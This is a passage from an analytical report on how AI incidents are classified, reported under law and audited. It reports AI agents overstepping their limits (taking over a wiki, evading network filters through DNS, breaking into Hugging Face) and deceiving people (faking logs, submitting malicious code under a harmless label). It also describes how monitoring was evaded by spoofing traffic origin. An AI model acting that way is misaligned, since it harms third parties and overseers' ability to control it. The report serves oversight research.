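| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | True rate implied by an observed 6.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 2.0% |
| 0.60 | 0.95 | 2.7% |
| 0.80 | 0.96 | 3.3% |
| 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.7% |
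| 0.80 | 0.93 | −0.7% |

Changing the assumed specificity by one percentage point raises or lowers the estimate by about two thirds. The negative rate in the last row means the assumed specificity is too low for this queue, or the reviewer raised unusually few false alarms by chance.

Few developers will know a reviewer's specificity well enough to estimate the incident rate precisely. If a reviewer correctly classified 95% of 500 cases that investigators had confirmed were harmless, the 95% interval for specificity would run from about 0.93 to 0.97. The implied incident rate could then be anywhere from zero to 4.4%. Even if the error rates were known perfectly, chance variation among 1,000 cases would leave an interval for the incident rate from about zero to 4%.

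Investigating the 65 escalated cases is usually better. If investigators confirm that 16 are serious, this removes the false alarms, so specificity no longer matters. Dividing 16 by a sensitivity of 0.80 gives an estimate of 20 serious cases. With a sensitivity of 0.575, the value when summaries hide six of the 20, the estimate would be 28. Investigating a sample of the cases that nobody escalated would help show which sensitivity is right. Both estimates cover only flagged cases.

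Public counts rarely come with this information. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*, relaying an Axios report, describes tens of thousands of incidents of varying severity, including failed attempts. Most have caused no real-world harm. Axios's sources said the labs conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs. If 300,000 runs contained no incidents, reviewers with a specificity of 0.95 would still wrongly report 15,000. The incidents in the article may be real, but a reader can't turn the total into a rate without knowing what the labs counted and how often they were wrong.

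### Trends, safety cases and pause triggers

A small change in reviewer accuracy can look like a large change in an AI system. If the true incident rate in the invented queue doubles from 2% to 4%, one reviewer's count rises from 65 to 80. If the true rate stays at 2% but the reviewer's specificity slips from 0.95 to 0.93, the count rises to about 85. A chart of monthly incidents would therefore show a larger increase from the slip in specificity than from the doubling of real incidents.

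The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose serious incidents double to 40 while reviewers become more lenient, so that sensitivity falls to 0.60 and specificity rises to 0.97. The count falls from 65 to 53, and the developer might report an improvement.

Reviewer sensitivity affects safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer may want to cite a year without a confirmed serious incident. If incidents occur independently and the developer catches all of them, such a year is compatible with an underlying rate of up to about three a year, at 95% confidence. With a reviewer sensitivity of 0.80 the limit is 3.7, and with 0.575 it is 5.2. If the monitor and its filter also pass only half of all incidents to the reviewers, the limit at a sensitivity of 0.575 exceeds 10. A safety case that cites the absence of incidents should therefore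 give the sensitivity of the whole pipeline and the evidence for it.

Pause triggers have the same weakness. Suppose a developer promises to pause deployment if a reviewer calls at least 80 of the next 1,000 flagged cases serious. If the true rate is still 2%, the chance of a pause is about 3%. Doubling the true rate raises that chance to about 50%. A pause is even more likely, at about 70%, if the true rate stays at 2% but careless reviewing lowers specificity to 0.93 and nothing else changes.

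Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose a trigger based on change for harms that are continuous and widespread, such as psychological harm from chatbots. Banks already do this with fraud losses, comparing them with a baseline and escalating when they exceed a set tolerance. The proposal seems right for harms with no clear beginning, since a trigger that fires whenever any harm exists would fire all the time. But it depends on consistent measurement, so the developer should check its reviewers for drift before acting on a rise in reported harm.

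For discrete incidents, a single confirmed case of a specified kind is a better trigger than a count, because investigators can check it directly. Tom's Hardware describes OpenAI's suspension of training in September 2026 as a response to one such incident. A count can still prompt an investigation. It seems unwise to tell reviewers how close the count is to the limit, since a reviewer who knows that one more "serious" rating will halt a colleague's project may hesitate to give it.

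### When a classification starts a reporting duty

Some classifications start a legal deadline. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law's reporting provisions recognise four kinds of critical safety incident:

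- Someone gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. Such risks involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
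- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Gomez and colleagues quote a broader version of the first kind, which includes property damage. It comes from section 1107 of the Labor Code, where SB 53 put its whistleblower protections. They conclude that only the deception clause applies without confirmed harm, and the same is true in the reporting provisions. Applying that clause also requires the most judgment from reviewers, who must decide whether the model was deceptive and how much the episode adds to a catastrophic risk.

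The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets shorter deadlines for some events. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* mentions five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The code also allows two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and 10 for a death. Companies that have signed the code report to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Theft of model weights can count as a breach under the code even if no further harm follows, so the code fills part of a gap that Gomez and colleagues found in the EU's AI Act.

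In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of highly capable agents. The agencies use "super intelligence" (SI), the Trump administration's term for AI. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, an "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures for limiting the task or maintaining human oversight. A near miss is an event that stops short of this but presents a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

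| Scheme | What starts it | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour duty, an appropriate authority |
| EU code of practice | A serious incident involving the model | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days from becoming aware, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
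| US agencies' practices | A control incident or near miss | None, because the practices are voluntary | Affected parties, NIST, the National Security Agency and, where appropriate, the public |

The US definition includes "implicit" policies, so it would count an obvious but unwritten limit. That helps with cases like Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, where no prompt stated which systems were in scope.

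The term "uninstructed" will probably cause new disputes. An action doesn't qualify if the operator or an adversary directed it, for instance through prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, calls this exclusion a blind spot. The exclusion is defensible for research into what agents do unprompted, but a reviewer may not know at first whether an injection occurred. It would be safer to record adversary involvement in a separate field and start the response before that field is settled.

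Asking reviewers separately whether an action was uninstructed and whether it was significant would show where they disagree. Mengesha and colleagues asked about the parts of their incident descriptions separately in this way. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* lists consistent terminology for classifying incidents among the topics of the May workshop. Shared terms should help, although "significant" will still need examples.

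The agencies advise organizations to meet any applicable obligation to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA. For now, only federal civilian agencies have such an obligation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. A pending rule would require companies that run critical infrastructure to report within 72 hours of reasonably believing that a qualifying incident occurred.

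When a reporting deadline runs from "discovery" or "awareness", a disagreement between reviewers can change the due date. Suppose one reviewer calls a case minor on June 1, a second calls it serious on June 8, and investigators confirm it on June 20. A 15-day deadline expires on June 23 if discovery means the first "serious" rating, and on July 5 if it means confirmation. The EU code also covers incidents where a company suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved, so waiting for proof would be risky. Neither text gives a method for converting a split between reviewers into a probability. The cautious course is to count from the first "serious" rating and correct the report later if necessary.

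If the only reviewer wrongly calls a reportable case minor, nobody starts counting the days to the reporting deadline. A reviewer with a sensitivity of 0.80 would miss one reportable case in five, if those cases are as hard to recognise as other serious ones.

Even perfect reviewers would miss harms that the definitions exclude. Gomez and colleagues applied their own eight escalation criteria to 10 incidents to see whether each would trigger international escalation, and on what evidence. Five did, two triggered a lower-level alert, and three triggered neither. Two of the five escalated only because the criteria allowed related cases to be counted together. In one of these, the chatbot Grok generated about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at its peak, though any single image might have scored only two or three out of five for severity. A reviewer who classifies cases one at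 a time can apply the rules correctly to every case and still miss such an incident. The exercise tested the criteria and did not measure how consistently other people would apply them.

### OpenAI's disclosure tracks

Companies also publish incident reports voluntarily. A NIST workshop presentation, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), separates the ongoing exchange of safety knowledge from formal notices to a government body about a qualifying incident. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on September 16, 2026, belongs mainly to the first kind. It came with six reports on unexpected or concerning behavior.

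According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI defines misalignment broadly, as behavior inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Any employee can flag a possible case. Investigators then assess what happened, what remains unknown, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to disclose it. They place each case in one of three tracks:

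| Track | Cases | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Need little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Need more technical review | 12 business days |
| Large investigation | Complex, and may involve notifying third parties or a wider safety review | No fixed timetable |

The choice of track is also an important classification. If one investigator considers a case minor and another considers it large, they disagree about whether it has a target of 12 business days or no target at all. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) notes that OpenAI told reporters the Hugging Face attack would have gone to the slowest track. Complex cases take longer, and publishing early could mislead people or expose a victim's weaknesses. Still, the public has the least assurance about timing for the incidents it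 would most want to know about. A short first notice with a fixed deadline would help, even if the full account came months later.

Senior safety and alignment leaders at OpenAI decide whether a case needs further investigation, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The article also reports that OpenAI plans to develop more objective criteria with outsiders. OpenAI could test its present criteria by having two people separately assign tracks to the same past cases.

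The six OpenAI reports can't be used to calculate an incident rate. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* mentions 27 instances in which an unreleased model altered the summaries it used to continue its work, but OpenAI warned that the reports describe individual instances and don't show how often misalignment occurs. The period the reports cover also depends on which date one counts from. OpenAI says it observed the behavior in the previous six months, but CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* dates the earliest case to October 2025, about 11 months before publication.

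### The wiki incident

OpenAI wrote the framework after criticism of how it had handled an earlier case, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki for software developers in spring 2026. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The Next Web puts the number at about 18,000. OpenAI already knew about the activity when the researchers published their findings in September.

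OpenAI, which had treated the episode as misalignment, said it did not disclose the activity because it wasn't a security incident and resembled behavior the company had already reported. The Next Web accepts the distinction between misalignment and security incidents, and finds that the case fits none of the EU code's categories cleanly. The case doesn't obviously meet SB 53's definition either, since there was no reported death or injury and the deception clause requires a greater catastrophic risk.

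The answer would probably be different under the US agencies' definition, published the following month. Its examples of control incidents include unauthorised communications with external parties, and thousands of posts on someone else's website seem significant. Two competent reviewers could therefore agree on every fact and reach opposite conclusions if one was asked about a security incident and the other about a control incident.

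This looks more like a failure of the rules than of the reviewers. If OpenAI's procedure linked public disclosure to security incidents, better agreement among reviewers would only have made non-disclosure more consistent. OpenAI seemed to partly accept this when it promised criteria for unauthorised activity that falls short of a security breach.

Reuters reported that OpenAI's leadership had known about the episode for weeks and kept it hidden while dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack. That report allows a less charitable reading, in which someone decided against disclosure first and relied on the classification afterwards. A spokesperson denied that the company's legal team had discouraged an investigation. Public evidence can't settle the matter, because OpenAI has not published the original ratings, their dates or any dissent. A locked record of the first classification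 would show whether the rule was bad or someone ignored a good one.

### The training incident of September 20

Four days after OpenAI published its framework, one of its internal research models got around network filters during training. It routed queries through the training environment's own DNS resolver, the service that looks up internet addresses, and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, according to Tom's Hardware, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

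Detection worked, and the first human response was quick. Eliminating the three minutes before the acknowledgement would have made almost no difference. The automatic stop failed to act, and better agreement among reviewers would not have fixed that.

The two and a half hours that followed are harder to interpret, because an acknowledgement shows that someone saw the alert but not what they concluded from it. The person may have recognised a serious incident and assumed that the automatic stop had worked. Or they may have thought the alert was minor, lacked the authority to stop the run, or spent the time trying to stop it. Only mistaking the alert for a minor one would be a classification failure.

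To tell these apart, a developer needs to record separate times for the alert, the acknowledgement, the first severity rating, the order to stop and the confirmation that the system has stopped. It could also require whoever acknowledges a serious alert to check that the agent is no longer running. The US practices recommend testing shutdown mechanisms before restarting agents after an incident. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that the practices call for shutdown policies covering unintended activity, control failures and monitor outages. A drill would have tested OpenAI's automatic stop better than double-reviewing any number of transcripts.

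TechRadar reports that a false tip from one of Anthropic's models to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. Reviewers can't classify an incident before anyone finds it, so that delay reflects detection rather than reviewer reliability. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents breached a government portal for Medicare statistics, but the cause of that delay is less clear. Some of those days may have passed before OpenAI discovered the breach, some while it assessed the severity, and some after that. The total alone doesn't show whether OpenAI needed better monitoring, better reviewers or a stricter rule about telling victims.

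The Eurasia Review opinion article *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* proposes a standard record for such incidents. It would cover the agent's assignment, what the agent did beyond it, how the incident was detected and contained, any effect on third parties, and the conditions for resuming work. It would also give the evidence for the classification and separate observed behavior from guesses about the agent's intentions. The record would be much more useful for finding out who or what had failed if it also included the reviewers' first ratings and the time of each decision.

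## What outside auditors can check

A record of first ratings and decision times would also let an outside auditor check whether reviewers followed their rulebook, whether cases disappeared before anyone read them, and what the developer did about the serious ones. In 2026, when outsiders first got deep access to AI developers' internal systems, they studied monitors and agents but not the people who classify incidents.

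### Auditing the review process

The auditor starts with the rulebook, including every earlier version and the date each took effect, because judging a March rating by a rule written in June would be unfair. If a developer narrowed its definition of "serious" a week after a run of serious ratings, the auditor should also ask who proposed the change and classify some earlier cases under both versions.

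The next step is to count from raw records how many flags the monitor raised, how many the filters discarded and how many reached a person. An auditor who looks only at the review queue can't see what never entered it. During the eleven months in which Anthropic logged no flags from its outside contractors, an auditor could have noticed the problem only by asking why so much traffic had produced no flags. The auditor should also pick some flags at random from the monitor's log and follow each one to a final decision.

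The developer should not choose the sample that auditors review, even if it means well. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study what the agents had done. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the team at first worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion.

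To test whether the transcripts OpenAI first supplied were complete, the investigators took random messages from the agents' shared message board and searched the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. OpenAI repeated the test with more messages and found that the transcripts contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied a larger set, found with a simpler search, and the investigators traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the combined set. METR describes OpenAI as cooperative throughout, so the incomplete first selection seems to have been an honest mistake.

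An auditor of incident review can have the developer freeze a list of every flag, including discarded ones, and then draw cases from it independently. Even a complete set of transcripts may contain false records, so the auditor should compare some transcripts with records that the agents could not edit. In about 7% of the Hugging Face transcripts, agents had faked some of the recorded commands or outputs, mostly as small tests.

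The auditor then classifies the cases using only the files the reviewers had, without seeing the reviewers' ratings, the monitor's verdict or what happened afterwards. It helps to classify them again with everything the developer has since learned. The first classification helps show whether the reviewer's decision was reasonable at the time, and the second helps show whether it was right.

The auditor waits until then to compare these answers with the original decisions, category by category, and to check what the developer did in the cases where they disagree. A reviewer may have rated a deletion as minor, but an engineer stopped the agent anyway. In another case, the reviewer may have correctly answered "serious", but nobody read the message for a week. The first case lowers the agreement rate and the second raises it, even though the second probably did more harm. The auditor should therefore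 also check what the developer did in some cases where everyone agreed.

### Figures to request

An auditor should ask for the following figures before the visit, with the underlying counts.

| Figure | What it helps show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Flags raised, discarded and read by a person | Where cases drop out | Leaves out activity that nobody monitors |
| Share of cases double-reviewed, and how the developer chose them | How much evidence there is about consistency | Double review of escalated cases alone reveals no misses |
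| Agreement by category before discussion | Whether reviewers pick out the same serious cases | Overall agreement mostly reflects harmless cases |
| Results on planted cases, both serious and harmless | Whether reviewers recognise known incidents | Planted cases may be too easy |
| Changes of severity after review, with dates and reasons | Who overrules reviewers, and on what evidence | Most honest corrections lower the rating |
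| "Cannot tell" answers and what became of them | Whether anyone looks for missing evidence | A low share may mean that reviewers guess |
| Results of investigating cases that nobody escalated | How many incidents reviewers miss | A small sample may contain none by luck |
| Time from flag to first reading, rating and action | Whether review comes early enough to matter | Averages hide the slowest cases |

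A long list of severity downgrades is normal, and doesn't suggest that managers are pressing reviewers to play incidents down. Correcting every mistake that one reviewer makes in the invented queue of 1,000 cases would lower 49 ratings and raise four. Downgrades made without new evidence are more worrying, especially if the person who made them runs the project that a pause would delay.

### When the auditor disagrees with the reviewers

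An auditor can be wrong too. Suppose the auditor of the invented queue is as accurate as the reviewer and makes errors independently of the reviewer's. The auditor rereads all 65 cases that the reviewer called serious and a random 135 of the other 935.

| Reviewer's answer | Cases reread | Auditor disagrees on | Auditor is right on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 65 | 50 | 47 |
| Not serious | 135 | 7 | 0 or 1 |

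The auditor and the reviewer are equally accurate, but serious cases are so rare that when the two disagree, the one who answered "not serious" is nearly always correct. If the developer assumed that the auditor was always right, it would treat the seven cases that only the auditor called serious as the reviewer's misses, scale them up to nearly 50 across the queue, and put the reviewer's sensitivity at about 0.24 instead of 0.80.

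An auditor and a reviewer may also disagree because they had different evidence. An auditor who knows that a customer later lost data may find the warning signs obvious, while a reviewer may know that a strange-looking command is routine in that team. If both read the same file under the same rule, some of these differences disappear, but only further evidence can settle the rest.

An additional review doesn't always improve an assessment. METR used AI agents to analyse the Hugging Face transcripts. In one transcript, an agent had submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless description. The first AI analyst did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive, and a second suggested that the first may have overstated the concern. METR's researchers considered the act straightforwardly malicious.

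Outside auditors are more persuasive when they name something specific that the developer missed, because the developer can check it. METR (2026) did this in its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, noting some low-severity misaligned behaviors that Anthropic's alignment assessment had not caught. In an earlier review, METR (2025) disagreed with Anthropic about whether Claude Opus 4 could be reasoning in misaligned ways without the evaluations revealing it, a dispute that is much harder to settle. METR also made practical recommendations in that review about how Anthropic tracks incidents.

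### Embedded assessments and their cost

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators access like an employee's to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. The evaluators would check whether flags reach a suitable reviewer soon enough to prevent harm. They would examine the escalation rules and queues, count the flags that filters discard, and use incident logs to see how staff handled past flags.

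Speed matters especially during training, because harmful behavior can spread into the model's weights or into data for later training. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators re-examine flagged training episodes to judge whether they were harmful. This is close to an independent reclassification, and blinding it would take little extra effort. Their examples of useful evidence do not include agreement between reviewers. That seems a gap, because a prompt review is of little use if the next reviewer would have decided differently.

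The first such assessment was in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's agent monitoring. Changing a single setting could make an agent's traffic appear to come from somewhere else, and the monitor would then ignore it. The monitor also missed work that agents passed to sub-agents, a bug that Anthropic fixed within 24 hours. Charnock and colleagues point out that METR didn't report assessing escalation or review. They expect an assessment that also covered these to take longer than three weeks.

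The Hugging Face investigation was the second. Two METR employees and one from Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and used roughly $400,000 in free API credits from OpenAI to run the AI analysts, or about $300 per transcript before counting anyone's time. Their agreement excluded OpenAI's own investigation process, so the report contains no evidence about how well OpenAI's staff classified what they saw.

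The $400,000 is a poor guide to the cost of auditing reviewers, because many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens and the team ran twelve searches over the full set. One auditor reading 200 ordinary flagged cases at 50 a week would finish in four weeks, plus the time needed to investigate disagreements.

Despite the money spent, the investigators were also left uncertain. The AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages, which the investigators struggled to check. One analyst overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled the investigators. If an auditor uses AI to read cases, a model that played no part in the incident would be better, and people should read a random sample of the same cases.

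METR has proposed that independent researchers also trace the root causes of an incident, including the training that may have encouraged it. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and that a narrower first inquiry could establish basic facts sooner. For reviewer decisions, a first inquiry could cover only the original ratings, who made them, and what each person had seen.

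### METR's severity scale

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. Eighteen came from METR's own evaluations, 24 from public documents, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR rates each case on overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection).

Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers behavior within the bounds of the task. Higher tiers involve getting around routine security or monitoring, and the highest involves resisting an active human investigation or attempts to shut the agent down. Claude Opus 4.7 then places each incident within its tier, scoring overreach by how hard the same act would have been for a human and deception by how hard it would have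 been to discover reliably.

The scale measures something other than harm. An agent that openly deletes several hundred jobs by mistake may do a lot of damage but score low on both scales, and an agent that hides a trivial shortcut may score higher on deception. An incident team could use both kinds of rating, but an auditor should not treat a difference between them as an error.

METR publishes the rubric, the prompts and the individual scores, so others can repeat the grading. In its summary of the method, METR does not mention a second grader or a comparison with human scores, so outsiders cannot judge from it how reliable the scores are. Seven of the incidents come from Anthropic's report on Opus 4.7, so the model was probably grading its own behavior. Two people could easily test the scale by scoring all 44 incidents separately. But many of the public descriptions are very short, and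 neither human graders nor the model can recover details that a company left out.

### What developers publish

No AI developer appears to have published how often its incident reviewers agree. Developers have published results for their monitors. Anthropic, for example, reports that its monitors catch more than 80% of test cases. But as Charnock and colleagues note, Anthropic acknowledges that it has not extensively evaluated the stages in which software summarises flagged cases and people review them.

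Separate work at GovAI in 2026 concluded that outsiders can't judge the whole monitoring process from what developers make public. A test case that the monitor flags can still be dropped by a later filter or dismissed by a reviewer. Suppose a monitor flags 80% of test cases, later filters pass on half of those, and reviewers escalate 80% of what they see. The whole process then catches 32%, but a reader who saw only the monitor's rate would think it caught 80%.

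GovAI's researchers proposed that developers publish how often test cases reach a reviewer and how often reviewers then escalate them. Publishing these rates would be a big improvement and would reveal little that an attacker could use. Developers should also publish how often reviewers escalate harmless test cases and how often two reviewers agree.

### Access, confidentiality and independence

Evaluators want broad access because some failures can't be seen from outside. METR considered the flaw in Anthropic's monitoring hard to find without knowing the company's infrastructure. Similarly, an auditor who reads only the written procedure for incident review won't learn whether reviewers skip the transcript on busy days. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators see whatever employees doing similar risk assessments can see, and that a developer explain any refusal.

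Developers worry that an audit might expose trade secrets or create records that could be used against them in court. In one case that Charnock and colleagues cite, a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach. A list of incidents that reviewers wrongly dismissed could be just as useful to someone suing an AI company. Developers could avoid this risk by refusing voluntary audits.

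Some of these worries are easier to address in an audit of reviewers than in a security audit. The auditor can read transcripts on the developer's computers in its office and take away only classifications and counts. A table of how often two reviewers answered "serious" reveals almost nothing about how a model works. The legal risk is harder to remove, and it may explain some of the reluctance to measure agreement between reviewers.

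Control over publication matters as much as access. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the Hugging Face report except the scope and terms of the work, although METR stated where it thought important material was missing. Participating companies could not veto METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but each could withdraw silently before approving the use of its information. Such terms let a company with embarrassing results leave without the public knowing that it took part. Announcing each audit before it starts would prevent this.

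Auditors also depend on the companies they examine. METR accepts free credits but no payment for this work. It acknowledges that its need for good relationships affected its judgment calls, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It still stands by its conclusions.

Paid auditors have a more obvious conflict of interest. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. Other evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic says standards for funding, access and reporting are still unsettled, and it is discussing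 pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

The open letter's rule seems right. Charnock and colleagues also suggest rotating evaluators, imposing a waiting period before they can work for the developer or a competitor, and having colleagues who are not embedded review the findings. Rotation is difficult because each new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems and few people are qualified. None of these rules would help if the developer picked the cases. An unpaid auditor with no conflicts of interest would still have been misled by the first 285 Hugging Face transcripts.

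### Audit duties and voluntary commitments

Current laws require some outside scrutiny, but the duties that Charnock and colleagues quote do not specifically require anyone to test incident reviewers:

| Source | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Illinois' SB 315 | Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties, and hire one each year to audit their compliance with the law's framework section |
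| EU code of practice | Companies that sign it must have qualified, independent outsiders conduct model evaluations |
| California's SB 53 | Developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule |

Illinois comes closest to an outside check on incident review because it requires an audit. How much of incident review the audit would cover probably depends on what the developer's framework promises. An auditor could check a commitment to double review of severe cases, but not a promise of only "appropriate review." The EU requirement covers tests of models, and California's covers reports that the developer writes itself.

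The voluntary commitments are broader but vaguer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has promised embedded evaluators ongoing access. Under his proposal, the company could redact sensitive or confidential material but not findings that are merely unfavorable. Sam Altman of OpenAI has also promised evaluators the kind of access an employee has. In late September 2026, leaders of both companies and other major developers signed an accord at the White House that commits them to independent external auditors. As Tom's Guide points out, the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders can see, which risks they investigate and what the public learns.

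Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Evaluators would take serious or unresolved concerns first to a senior employee responsible for safety and then to the board. In time, they could take the worst cases to a government body if the company failed to act. A quarterly report could include the reviewers' table of counts, with serious cases pooled over several quarters.
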